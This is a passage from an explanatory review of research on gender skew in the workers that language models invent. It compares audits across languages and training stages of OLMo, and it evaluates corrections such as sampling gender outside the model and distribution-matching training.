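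No occupation reached 0 or 100 percent women in this audit. That is weak evidence that the models kept the minority gender in each job, because the main test ran at a temperature of 0, where a model gives its most probable answer each time. A model that always chose "she" in 15 of the 20 sentences and "he" in the other five would produce a result of 75 percent women, even though no single sentence produced both genders. The share mostly measures differences between sentences, plus any effect of the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled. Smaller runs at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 gave the same overall pattern, but they also pooled the 20 sentences.

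### Why the audits disagree

The audits that let models write freely in English found more women than the Chinese audit did, but they also differ from it in almost every other respect.

| Audit | What the model had to do | Language | Standard | Women's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Linden and colleagues | Fill in a profile with a gender field | English | US labour statistics | Above the standard for three of four models, below it in the pooled regression |
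| *More Women, Same Stereotypes* | Open a story and name the main character | English | US labour statistics and people's ratings | Far above both standards |
| Mickel and colleagues | Write a persona or biography | English | US labour statistics | Above the standard |
| Audit of DeepSeek and Qwen | Choose "he" or "she" in a sentence | Chinese | Chinese census | Somewhat below the standard |

The choice of model can't easily explain the difference, because two closely related versions of DeepSeek erred in opposite directions. V3 gave women too small a share in the Chinese sentences, and V3.1 gave them too large a share at the median job in the English profiles. The update could have changed the result, but the task and the language also differed.

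The task probably affects the results. To write a profile or a story, a model invents a person, usually starting with a name. In the Chinese test, it only had to complete a sentence about a worker, and it had no neutral option. A model may have learned to make invented characters women without learning to prefer "she" in an ordinary sentence about work. Language could add to this effect, since written Chinese also uses the character for "he" when a person's gender is unknown. "He" in a Chinese answer is therefore weaker evidence that the model is describing a man than a man's name in an English story.

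The average also depends on which jobs are listed. The Chinese list includes many factory, farm and building jobs, such as masons and machine operators. In English, the excess of women was mostly in professional jobs, and men still dominated manual work. A model that treats each job the same way in both languages could therefore show too many women on a list with many engineers and authors, and fewer on a list with many masons and drivers.

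The choice of standard alone can determine whether a model appears to overstate or understate women's share of jobs. The median job is about 36 percent women on the list that van der Linden and colleagues used and 53 percent women on the list in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. A model that made half the workers in every job women would be 14 points too high at the median of the first list and 3 points too low at the median of the second. The Chinese standard may also be out of date for some jobs, because it comes from the 2010 census.

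None of the four audits gave one model the same jobs and the same task in both languages, so they can't show which of these differences matters most. Their findings on exaggeration are more consistent. In both the English profiles and the Chinese sentences, models overstated the majority gender's share of many jobs, and this held for models from the United States, France and China.

### How the models describe women and men

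Mickel and colleagues developed a four-step method, called GAS(P), to test whether a model that writes about many women still describes them differently from men.

1. Ask for personas and biographies with the gender stated, and again with the gender left out.
2. Label each text in the second group as describing a woman or a man, based on its pronouns and titles such as "Ms".
3. Find the words that are significantly more common for one gender within the same job and model, and measure whether they resemble the words the model uses when the prompt states that gender.
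4. Read those words in context and compare them with research on stereotypes.

They applied this method to 63 occupations with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Comparing texts within a single job matters because otherwise a word like "patients" could count as female just because the model writes about many female nurses.

The measure in the third step uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The researchers start with the distinctive words from texts in which the model itself chose to write about a woman. They measure the distance from each word to the nearest distinctive word in texts where the prompt asked for a woman, and average the distances. They do the same with texts where the prompt asked for a man, and subtract the second average from the first. A negative score, such as the −0.3 that averages of 0.2 and 0.5 would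 give, means the words are closer to those for requested women. A positive score means they are closer to those for requested men, and 0 means no difference.

The scores for women and men differed significantly in all three models. When a model chose to write about a woman, it described her much as it did when asked for a woman, and the same was true of men. The difference also grew on average from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, even though the newer model wrote about women more often.

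In an early version of the paper, words about care, empathy, nurturing, mental health, the environment and appearance were mostly distinctive of women. Some sports words were distinctive only of women and the rest only of men. Words about family were more often distinctive of men, the reverse of a familiar stereotype. The researchers suggest that a developer may have tried to correct that stereotype.

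Other words that were more common for women, such as those about excellence, resilience and inspiration, sound like compliments. Mickel and colleagues consider these harmful too. They argue that praising a woman for her resilience treats unfair conditions as something for her to overcome, when employers and institutions ought to change them. They also object that words about advocacy and diversity make that work look like women's responsibility.

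The counts show that the words differ, but the claim of harm is open to dispute. It rests on research about how such words work in the media, universities and politics, and nobody tested whether readers of these biographies come to expect more resilience from women. A statistically significant difference in a word's frequency can also be small, so a reader of a single biography might not notice it. The findings on care and appearance are easier to interpret because they match stereotypes that people already apply to women at work.

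GAS(P) also can't compare how men and women are described in the jobs where erasure is worst. The researchers included a job only if each gender made up at least 10 percent of the texts, because they needed at least 100 texts about each. In the administrative assistant example, there are no descriptions of men to compare with those of women.

In the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected, three of the four models typically gave women and men in the same job the same median salary, while Gemini typically gave men $750 more. The real median gap across the jobs the researchers could compare is $7,592. Like GAS(P), this comparison leaves out every job in which a model produced profiles of only one gender, so only 11 to 24 jobs remained, depending on the model.

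The equal salaries in these profiles are compatible with the unequal salary advice that other researchers found. A model may fill in a profile with a typical figure for the job, but to advise a candidate it has to estimate how much that person should ask for.

### People outside the two categories

Most of these audits compare women with men and can't detect anyone else. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* uses software to classify names by gender, but a name rarely shows that someone is non-binary. The Chinese test offered only "he" and "she".

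Mickel and colleagues looked for non-binary workers in the models' texts. They counted a text as describing a non-binary worker if it used a term such as "non-binary" and had more neutral pronouns than male and female ones combined. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 produced no such text for any of the 63 occupations, and GPT-4o-mini produced none for 35. The researchers cite a survey in which about 1.6 percent of people in the United States identified as non-binary, a share that GPT-4o-mini exceeded in 12 occupations. With 100 texts per prompt, chance could explain the absence of non-binary workers from any one occupation, but not from all 63.

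Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) ran a larger test of pronouns in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*. They tested 22 models with "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns, which are newer alternatives such as "xe" and "ze". To test occupations, they gave the models short openings such as "My friend is a doctor" and recorded the pronouns that followed. They used 80 jobs, half dominated by men and half by women.

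No model used a neopronoun unless the prompt did, and "they" rarely made up more than 10 percent of the pronouns. Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" 72 percent of the time, "he" 26 percent and "they" 2 percent. The models used "they" more often in sentences about a friend's hobbies or personality, at 27 to 32 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. Naming a job seems to make a model, or at least Claude, more likely to use "he" or "she" instead of "they".

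Inability doesn't fully explain why the models don't introduce neopronouns, because they can often use less common pronouns when a prompt already does. In another part of the test, the models had to continue with the pronouns in the prompt. Claude 4 Sonnet did so correctly 75 percent of the time on average across the 11 sets of pronouns, and GPT-4o 73 percent.

Counts of "they" don't measure how often a model portrays non-binary workers, because the pronoun can also refer to someone whose gender is unspecified. A model could use "they" for every worker without portraying any of them as non-binary.

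Totals for "he" and "she" can hide stereotypes, because a model that overuses "he" for mostly male jobs and "she" for mostly female jobs can still produce balanced totals. Shan and colleagues describe Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 3 as relatively balanced, but an auditor would need the results for each job to know whether the minority gender appears in any of them.

Their occupational score does look at each prompt separately, but it leaves out "they" and treats an equal share for every other set of pronouns as ideal, so "xe" should appear as often as "she". A model that used "he" and "she" equally for every job would score only about 0.6 out of 1, and one that used only one pronoun for each job would score about 0.1. The score can therefore detect collapse, but a middling result doesn't show that a model treats women and men unequally.

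A group can also appear in a text but mostly in subordinate roles. *Laissez-Faire Harms* is based on 500,000 stories that five models from 2023 wrote about school, work and relationships. The models were prompted to write some stories about one successful character, such as a student who excels in a subject, and others about two characters in unequal positions, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. People from minority groups rarely appeared as the successful character, but much more often as the one who needed help. Claude 2.0 named a struggling student Juan 1,380 times and a star student Juan once.

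The workplace stories, which paired doctors with patients and lawyers with defendants, had the same problem. An auditor who counted every character would find the missing groups in these stories and might wrongly report that the model includes them. A story about an administrative assistant, for example, could contain several men without showing a man as the assistant. Auditors therefore have to record who does the job as well as who appears.

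### Which models the evidence covers

None of these audits tested a model released in 2026. Van der Linden and colleagues covered Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, both from 2025. Shan and colleagues ran most of their tests on commercial models in 2024 and added Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in May 2025. The other audits used older models. Researchers have tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.3, but they studied salary and career advice to users who had indicated their gender, so those results can't show whether a model leaves out the men in an occupation.

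Current models may not behave like their predecessors, because the gender skew has changed direction before. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* found that 82 percent of the main characters were men when it tested GPT-2 XL, an early model, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini made most of them women. Mickel and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was much more likely than GPT-4o-mini, a model from the same company, to show only a small share of women in jobs that men dominate. A newer model could have moved further towards women, moved back towards men, or become more varied.

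Companies could answer the question for their own models in system cards, which report how they tested a new release. Little work of this kind has been published. According to *Laissez-Faire Harms*, developers' audits of their own models have covered only limited contexts. Anthropic's 2023 experiment with pronouns for 60 occupations is one of the closer examples, but it measured the probability of a single missing word under different instructions, not the people a released chatbot invents.

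Mickel and colleagues believe, based on private conversations, that the makers of commercial models already knew their models wrote about women more often than men. The researchers could find no formal publication of this finding. They also could not confirm the cause, because OpenAI had not disclosed enough about how it trained GPT-4o-mini.

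## Finding where in training the skew arises

Suppose a chatbot describes 990 women and 10 men in 1,000 profiles of administrative assistants. At least three training histories could produce those counts. The base model, which has learned only from raw text, may already have returned 99 percent women because the text hardly mentions male assistants. Or the base model may have returned 90 percent women, and post-training then made women more likely in every job, multiplying the odds for this job by 11. Or post-training may have amplified the base model's existing majority, raising it from 90 percent to about 99, which could happen if raters prefer typical text.

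Collecting more profiles from the finished chatbot can't show when in training the skew arose. Results for other jobs can help distinguish a shift from exaggeration, but they can't show when either happened. That requires the training data and a copy of the model from each stage, and the makers of the best-known chatbots rarely release either. The OLMo models are an exception, and two studies have used them to follow gender and jobs through training. Both found that post-training increases the share of women in the model's outputs, but their results differ on the gender balance in the base model.

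### From the training text to the first OLMo

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied the original OLMo 7B language model and Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens that supplied its training text. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents that mention the job and counted how often female words such as "she" and male words such as "he" appeared in the same sentence as the job title.

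Only 28 of the 220 jobs appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8 percent. Overall, women had a smaller share of these jobs in the text than in the US workforce.

The count is a rough guide to who does each job in the text. "The secretary handed him the letter" adds a male word to the total for secretaries, although "him" refers to somebody else. If secretaries often share a sentence with a male boss, the count will understate how many secretaries are women.

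The researchers then had three versions of OLMo write about the same jobs: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, and the version after both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They used 23 prompts, four sampling settings and 50 responses for each combination, or about a million responses per version. They kept only responses whose gendered words all belonged to one gender.

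The base model followed its training text, Dolma, closely, but with a slightly lower share of women. Both later versions raised that share. The table gives the average difference from Dolma, in percentage points, for three of the 22 groups of jobs.

| Group of jobs | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | −3 | +16 | +37 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7 | +21 | +51 |
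| Construction and extraction | −7 | +5 | +10 |

Post-training moved engineers much further than construction workers, so some jobs stayed male while the overall balance changed.

Thaler and colleagues also measured how far each job was from an even split. The average distance over all jobs fell from 35 points in the base model to 21 after fine-tuning and 25 after preference training. In administrative support, which includes secretaries and receptionists, it rose from 12 points to 24 and then 31. A job whose workers were 81 percent women would be 31 points from an even split. Women hold about nine in ten secretarial jobs, so a model that moves away from an even split can also get closer to the actual workforce, and the score alone isn't enough to tell an improvement from a new stereotype.

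The data for the later stages offers a partial explanation. In the fine-tuning examples, 61 percent of the associations between jobs and gender were male, a milder imbalance than in Dolma. In the preference data, male words outnumbered female ones in both accepted and rejected replies, but the imbalance averaged 12.8 percent in the accepted replies and 20.4 percent in the rejected ones. Preference training moves a model away from replies like the rejected ones, so it could have added women to the model's outputs even though the accepted replies also leaned male. The researchers suggested this explanation but didn't test it directly by retraining the model on altered data.

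### Four versions of OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues ran a finer comparison on OLMo 3, again at the 7B size. They collected 19,200 narratives about 15 jobs from the base model and from the versions produced by three later stages of training. Half of the narratives came from prompts that left the gender open. For these, the researchers estimated that the odds of a narrative being about a woman were 2.31 times the base model's odds after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning.

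An odds ratio of 3.14 does not mean 3.14 times as many women. Suppose the base model made 90 percent of administrative assistants women. The conversion takes three steps:

1. Turn the share into odds: 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.
2. Multiply by the odds ratio: 9 × 3.14 = 28.3.
3. Turn the odds back into a share: 28.3 / 29.3 = 96.6 percent.

The number of men in 1,000 profiles would fall from 100 to 34. The table applies the same steps to three invented starting points.

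| Version | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Job starting at 20% women | Job starting at 50% | Job starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 2.31 (1.72 to 3.11) | 37% | 70% | 95% |
| After preference training | 2.77 (1.65 to 4.65) | 41% | 73% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 (2.14 to 4.62) | 44% | 76% | 97% |

Most of the increase came with fine-tuning. Preference training then multiplied the odds by only 1.2, and reinforcement learning by 1.13. There is much weaker evidence that these two later stages added anything, because the published intervals overlap widely and are for comparisons with the base model instead of with the previous version.

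The odds of a woman differ far more between jobs than between training stages. Compared with the odds for an artist, they were 8.21 times as high for a secretary and 7.40 times as high for a nurse, but only 0.016 times as high for a mechanic and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. If half of the artists were women, these ratios would make 89 percent of secretaries women but fewer than 1 percent of carpenters, and tripling the odds for every job would hardly change that gap.

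Gadhia and colleagues conclude that post-training added women across occupations while the base model's stereotypes persisted. The evidence that the stereotypes persisted is in the separate rates for each version, where the jobs held mostly by men remained the least likely to go to women. The ratios for individual jobs can't establish this, because the regression gives each job a single ratio for all four versions and so assumes that the order of the jobs never changes.

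Post-training also didn't start the skew in this model. In nearly all of the 84 candidate jobs the researchers checked, the base model already produced a higher share of women than the workforce has. The first OLMo's base model did the opposite. The two models were trained on different text, but the prompts may matter as much. Thaler and colleagues had the first OLMo's base model continue ordinary sentences, such as one beginning "On a typical day", while the OLMo 3 prompt introduced a personal narrative and listed name, gender and ethnicity as details to fill in. As in the English and Chinese audits, inventing a character may produce more women than completing a sentence does.

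If the base model already makes most doctors women, a later increase in their share is harder to interpret. Later training could have exaggerated the existing majority in each job, or it could have shifted all jobs toward women. Among carpenters, exaggeration should remove the few remaining women, while a general shift should add some. A regression that lets each training stage affect each job differently could separate the two explanations.

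### How firm the stage comparison is

The prompt also changed at the largest step, from the base model to fine-tuning. The base model's prompt read "I am thinking of someone who is a [occupation]" and ended with the opening words of a narrative, while the later versions received an instruction that began "Think of someone". Some of the 2.31 may therefore reflect the wording. Thaler's team had the same problem, since they gave the base model unfinished statements and the tuned versions questions. Giving every version the base model's prompt could fix this, because a tuned model can usually continue a text too. The steps after fine-tuning, which are small and uncertain, don't have this flaw because all three later versions had the same prompt.

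The choice of jobs also limits the result. Gadhia and colleagues chose the 15 jobs partly from trial runs with the base model, and deliberately included some that are mostly male in reality but mostly female in the model's narratives. Women outnumbered men in the narratives for nearly all 84 candidate jobs, which suggests that the selection didn't create the skew, although it may have enlarged it. Some comparisons with the workforce are also loose, such as comparing "entrepreneur" with the official figure for miscellaneous managers. The results come only from English prompts and one family of small models, and a larger model trained on other data could behave differently.

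Post-training can affect how a model describes people as well as how often they appear. The evidence comes from the other half of the narratives, in which the prompt stated the gender. In the base model, narratives about women varied slightly more in content than narratives about men. Post-training increased the variety for men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 after fine-tuning and statistically indistinguishable from zero after the later stages. Women's narratives ended up about half a standard deviation less varied than men's. This difference largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself.

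Occupation influenced tone more than gender did. The researchers scored how favourably each narrative presented its subject socially, and teachers came out 2.15 standard deviations above mechanics. The gap between women and men in the base model was 0.20.

### Why the tuning data doesn't explain the increase

The fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 contains 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, so 51.9 percent of the gendered words are female. A model that started from an even split and copied this balance would make 51.9 percent of its characters women. From the same starting point, an odds ratio of 2.31 implies 70 percent.

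Mentions of jobs, by contrast, skew male. Gadhia and colleagues used a classifier to label the gender attached to each mention, and found that most of the 15 jobs and most of the 284 titles on their longer list were predominantly male. Secretarial work was an exception. A model that copied these associations would have shown more men in most jobs.

These counts rule out the simplest explanation, that the model absorbed the overall balance of its examples, but the data could still contribute to the skew. The classifier was applied only to the users' side of each example, whereas fine-tuning normally teaches a model to produce the replies. A modest number of replies featuring invented women could influence the model's stories more than millions of pronouns in emails and history questions. The stories about Elias and a lighthouse are a possible precedent. To test this, researchers could count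 the invented workers of each gender in the replies, remove or rebalance those examples, and repeat the fine-tuning.

### Associations behind balanced answers

Even if a developer adjusts a model until the assistants it invents match the gender ratio of the real workforce, the model may still link the job to women internally, and that link could reappear in another task. Researchers have looked for such links in several ways, but none directly measures the gender of invented assistants.

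One approach, the Word Association Test, measures stereotypes indirectly by asking a model to label words such as "home" and "work" with one of two names, such as Julia or Ben. The score is the proportion of family words given to the woman's name plus the proportion of work words given to the man's name, minus 1. If 90 percent of the family words go to Julia and 80 percent of the work words go to Ben, the score is 0.7. An even split scores 0. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Bai and colleagues, who created the test, found systematic stereotypes in models that showed little bias when asked openly.

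In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) measured a model's effort by the length of the reasoning it writes before it replies, much as the human implicit association test uses reaction time. In one condition, the prompt told the model always to file men under "career" and women under "family", then asked it to classify a name such as Steve. The other condition reversed the rule. The rule determines the correct answer in both conditions, so a difference in reasoning length can show up even when the answers are balanced.

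Four of the five models used more reasoning tokens when the rule went against the stereotype in all three gender tests: career and family, mathematics and arts, and science and arts. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 percent more on average across all ten tests, which also covered race, age and neutral topics such as flowers and insects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the pattern in the gender tests, and Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely reason. Its reasoning also discussed bias far more often than that of the other models whose reasoning was available.

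Longer reasoning shows that the models handle the two rules differently, but not why. The researchers found no ready explanation in the content of the reasoning. The tests also didn't name any jobs, so o3-mini's longer reasoning about "women and career" doesn't show how many of the secretaries it invents would be men.

Other researchers look inside the model, at the lists of numbers it uses to represent each token. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) compared these lists for pairs such as "she" and "he" in four open models. They found the main direction in which the words in each pair differ, then measured where 470 first names fell along it. When a sentence said that the person was a nurse, the name's representation moved towards the female end, while a job such as comedian moved it towards the male end. In three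 of the models, ambiguous names moved more than strongly male or female ones.

The researchers then gave the models real biographies, changing only the first name, and asked for the person's occupation. Llama 3.1 8B identified dietitians correctly more often when they had women's names, and pastors when they had men's. Across 28 jobs, the internal measure and the bias in the answers had a rank correlation of 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral. But the internal measure missed some jobs with biased answers, such as nurse, and flagged others without clear bias, such as physician. Examining a model's representations therefore can't replace counting its outputs.

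The clearest evidence of a hidden link comes from *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026), which found that a user's gender, race and socioeconomic status affected several open models' internal representation of that user's expertise, even where the outputs showed no disparity. Altering that representation directly changed the models' behaviour in a question-answering task and a hiring task, so the hidden difference can affect what models do. However, the experiment forced the change, and an ordinary prompt might never do so.

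A model's internal links between jobs and genders can even contradict its outputs. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four models more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender was unclear, covering 15 occupations. The models often represented the worker as female internally and then answered "male". The female signal peaked in the middle layers and faded before the answer. These models were interpreting photographs, so the result may not apply to invented profiles, but it shows that a model whose outputs are all male or all female may still represent the other gender internally.

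### What outsiders can say about commercial models

For commercial models, the evidence covers only the finished product. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* found mostly male characters in GPT-2 XL and mostly female ones in GPT-4o. Post-training could explain this change, because GPT-2 XL predates intensive post-training. But these are different models trained on different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

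The study's explanation, that developers may have tuned their models to include more women, is a guess. Raters may instead have preferred stories about women, or the base models may already have skewed toward women, as OLMo 3's did. The OLMo results make it more plausible that post-training affected the skew in other companies' models, but they don't show how OpenAI or Google trained theirs or what the developers intended.

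The companies could easily find out which stage of training produces the skew, because they have the intermediate copies of their models. They would need to give each copy the same prompts and publish the number of women and men in its outputs for every job. To identify the cause as well as the stage, they would also have to change the suspected data or reward and train that stage again.

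## Correcting the output and testing the correction

Most people who use a chatbot can't retrain it, but some corrections need only a different prompt or a few lines of code. The corrections here are ordered from easiest to hardest, and each suits different tasks.

### Leaving gender out

When a manager wants a card for a real assistant, the model can write "Thank you for all your help this year", which needs no pronoun, or ask which pronoun to use. Neither option misgenders the one assistant in ten who is a man. The largest model that Ganguli and colleagues tested mostly chose "their" when told to avoid stereotypes. A model is more likely to use "she" somewhere in a long letter, so the sender should search the text for gendered words. Asking the user doesn't work in software that sends letters automatically, because nobody is there to answer.

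For invented characters, neutral wording can hide that one gender is missing. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, tested this with stories about talking animals. They gave six models an unfinished line in which an animal says "I must go to the river", or to a farm, kitchen or store, and asked for up to three more sentences. The line gave no clue to the animal's gender. Using seven animals and several temperature settings, they collected 23,800 stories, then used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal.

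On average, the models called the animal "it" or repeated its name in 57.2 percent of the stories. The animal was male in 40.6 percent and female in 2.2 percent (513 stories). Only eight of the 3,400 bears were female. An auditor who measured only how often the models avoided gender would have missed the imbalance between male and female animals.

People who completed nearly the same story made the animal female 13.4 percent of the time. Finkley and colleagues therefore describe the models as six times less likely to create a female animal. But the people's stories were all set at a river. The models made the animal female in 2.8 percent of their river stories, so for that setting people were just under five times as likely to do so. The 1,327 people were volunteers recruited through *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet, and may not be typical.

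Finkley and colleagues argue that prioritizing neutrality can contribute to erasure, and they speculate that developers use neutral wording to guard against bias. They found neutrality and erasure together but did not show that one causes the other. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, in 85.3 percent of its stories, yet had the second-highest share of female animals. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least often, and only 1.8 percent of its animals were female.

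The percentages don't apply to jobs, partly because English speakers readily call an animal "it" but not an office worker. The direction of the skew can also differ. GPT-4o made most of its workers women in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, but its animals were 40.2 percent male and 2.8 percent female. If its developer did correct the gender balance of workers, the correction didn't extend to animals.

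### Drawing the gender outside the model

For invented workers, the most dependable way to get the chosen shares is to take the choice of gender away from the model. To produce 1,000 administrative assistants who match a workforce that is 90 percent women:

1. Make a list with 900 entries of "woman" and 100 of "man", and shuffle it.
2. For each entry, open a new session and send a prompt that states the gender, such as "Describe an administrative assistant who is a man. Give a name, an age and hobbies."
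3. Check that the profile has the stated gender. If it doesn't, send the same prompt again.
4. Count the women and men in the finished set.

This produces exactly 100 men. If there is no fixed total, the software can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each persona and ask for a man whenever the number is above 0.9. The number of men in a set of 1,000 will then vary a little around 100.

The repeated prompt in step 3 has to keep the same gender. Suppose a fifth of the prompts for a man fail to produce one, and the software draws a new gender after each failure. Some of the retries will then be for a woman, and the share of men will fall from 10 percent to about 8.

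The same method works for several traits at once if the table of shares includes a figure for each combination, such as Black men. Drawing gender and race separately would assume that the two are unrelated among workers in the job.

Nizam and Davis apply this method to pictures. Their tool turns a target gender mix into separate prompts, each stating a gender. For "librarian" and "social worker", an image generator mostly showed women by default, and setting an even target made its pictures more mixed without retraining. They report only sample pictures, so we can't tell how closely the output matched the target. In text, models usually follow a stated gender, as they did in the narratives Gadhia and colleagues collected.

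Drawing the gender at random outside the model controls how many men appear but not how the model describes them. Mickel and colleagues warn that simply adding more women to a model's output can spread harmful portrayals of women. Stating the gender may even make descriptions worse. In OLMo 3, it seemed to make the stories about women less varied.

Someone also has to draw the gender at random. A person who asks a chatbot for one assistant won't do that, so the provider would have to add a gender to the request without the user seeing it. The provider would then need a rule for which requests to leave unchanged.

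### Asking the model to be fair

If a model starts each request afresh, adding "avoid gender stereotypes" to the prompt can only change the odds of each gender within a single answer, because the model has no record of how many male assistants it has already produced.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions on the WinoBias pronoun puzzles. For each of 40 occupations, they compared how often a model picked that worker when the pronoun was "he" and when it was "she". They averaged the gaps, ignoring their direction. For Llama 3 8B, the average gap was 27.8 percentage points with an ordinary prompt and 25.8 with a fairness instruction. When the model had to explain possible stereotypes or revise its answer to remove them, the gap was slightly larger, between 29 and 30 points.

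The researchers also compared the size and direction of each occupation's gap under these instructions with the model's original pattern. The correlation stayed at about 0.96 or 0.97, so the pattern barely changed either.

Two other approaches reduced the gap in Llama 3 8B. One had the model work with neutral placeholders before it saw the original words. This cut the gap to 5.7 points, but in the three other models the biases still correlated at 0.88 or higher with the original ones. The other put reversed stereotypes before the question, such as a claim that most flutists are men. This cut the gap to 9.3 points but partly reversed the bias, with a correlation of −0.47. When the claims used "all" instead of "most", the model's accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype fell from 98 to 80 percent.

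Pronoun puzzles can't show whether men are missing from a model's outputs, however. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026), Jiang, Keleg and colleagues ran tests closer to the administrative assistant example. They repeatedly prompted four open models about 39 occupations in the United States and the United Kingdom and compared the gender shares in the responses with official statistics. In some tests, the prompt stated the target shares, for example that 90 percent of the responses should be male.

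Stating the gender shares in the prompt made the output match the workforce less closely in six of eight comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B and the US workforce, the average error rose from 13.1 to 22.9 percentage points. The model has to turn the percentage into a random choice, which models do badly. Ganguli and colleagues had more success with labour statistics in the prompt, but their model only had to fill in a single missing pronoun.

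### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues designed verbalized sampling to use what a model can describe instead of what it happens to produce. In their standard prompt, the user asks for five responses and a probability for each. Suppose a model returns profiles of Linda, Maria, Susan and Karen with probabilities that add to 0.9, and one of James with a probability of 0.1. Software that draws one profile according to these probabilities will pick James one time in ten. If the probabilities don't add to 1, the software first divides each by their total.

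The draw is easy to skip, but someone who keeps all five profiles gets a set with 20 percent men instead of 10. Another version of the prompt encourages unusual answers by asking only for responses with probabilities below 0.10, so it could produce too many male assistants.

The method relies on the idea that each kind of request has its own most typical answer. The most typical answer to "tell me a joke" is a single familiar joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical answer to a request for five jokes with their probabilities is a distribution of jokes close to the one the model learned from raw text. In creative writing, their method made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct prompting and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. More capable models benefited more.

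Verbalized sampling did less well in other tests. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. In one comparison, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 77.6 percent of the possibilities with the original verbalized sampling prompt and 76.3 percent with a plain one. Coverage measures whether rare answers appear at all, so it doesn't test whether the stated probabilities are accurate. In the small model that Arabi and colleagues tested, verbalized sampling removed only about 12 percent of the error.

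Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on the gender of workers. Even if it worked perfectly, it would reproduce the shares of men and women in the training text, which may not match the workforce. An auditor who already has target shares gets a more reliable result by sampling each worker's gender outside the model.

### Training the model to match a distribution

Arabi and colleagues changed the reward in reinforcement learning so that it depends on what the model's other answers look like. For each prompt, the model produces a group of 64 answers, and each answer earns

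reward = 2(q − p̂)

where q is the target share of that answer's outcome and p̂ is its share among the other 63 answers. For male assistants q is 0.1, and for female assistants it is 0.9. An outcome that is too rare earns a positive reward, and one that is too common earns a negative one.

The training method then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which makes answers above the average more probable and those below it less probable. The table shows how this would work for administrative assistants.

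| Men among 64 profiles | Reward for each man | Reward for each woman | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | −0.20 | No change |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.17 | Men become more likely |
| 7 | +0.01 | +0.02 | Almost no change |
| 20 | −0.40 | +0.43 | Women become more likely |

If a model has collapsed completely, all 64 profiles describe women, as in the top row. Each profile earns −0.20, and subtracting the average leaves zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. If it produces a man once in 1,000 profiles, only about 6 percent of groups will contain one. A developer might first have to fine-tune the model on some profiles of men, so that it produces some to reward.

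A simpler reward would score the whole group by how closely it matches the target, but all 64 answers would then get the same score, and subtracting the average would again leave zero. When Arabi and colleagues worked around this by comparing several groups, the typical error didn't fall on most of their training targets.

Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters using the reward for individual answers took about one hour on a single graphics processor. It removed 79 percent of the error on most of the distributions used in training, 67 percent on the same kinds of distribution with new parameters, and 36 percent on entirely new kinds. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions hardly changed. Training the model directly on the target probabilities fitted the training distributions better, but it lowered the general knowledge score by 10 points and the instruction-following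 score by 23.

Arabi and colleagues also trained the model on coloured balls drawn from an urn and on national survey answers. Some test prompts left out the probabilities, so the model had to infer them from the context, much as it would the gender mix of a job. Training reduced the error on these prompts by 56 to 69 percent. The model's general knowledge score fell by 2.1 points, a statistically significant drop.

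They did not test gender and jobs, and their method needs outcomes that software can recognise. For a free-form profile, a classifier would have to identify the gender, and its mistakes would affect the training. With the error rates of the classifier that Gadhia and colleagues used, training would appear to reach 10 percent men when the true share was about 5 percent.

Jiang and colleagues tested a training method on gender and jobs. They added a special token for each gender, and the model produces one of these tokens before it writes anything else. One part of the training matches the probabilities of these tokens to the target, and another teaches the model to write text that fits the chosen token. The table gives the average error against the US workforce, in percentage points.

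| Model | No correction | Shares stated in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Training with gender tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.0 | 23.1 | 24.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.9 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.5 | 31.0 | 23.7 | 6.8 |

When the target was an even split, ordinary fine-tuning (training on example responses in the target proportions) did about as well as the gender tokens, with an error of 5 to 9 points. Even a perfect model would show an error of about 4 points in that test, because Jiang and colleagues collected only 100 outputs per occupation.

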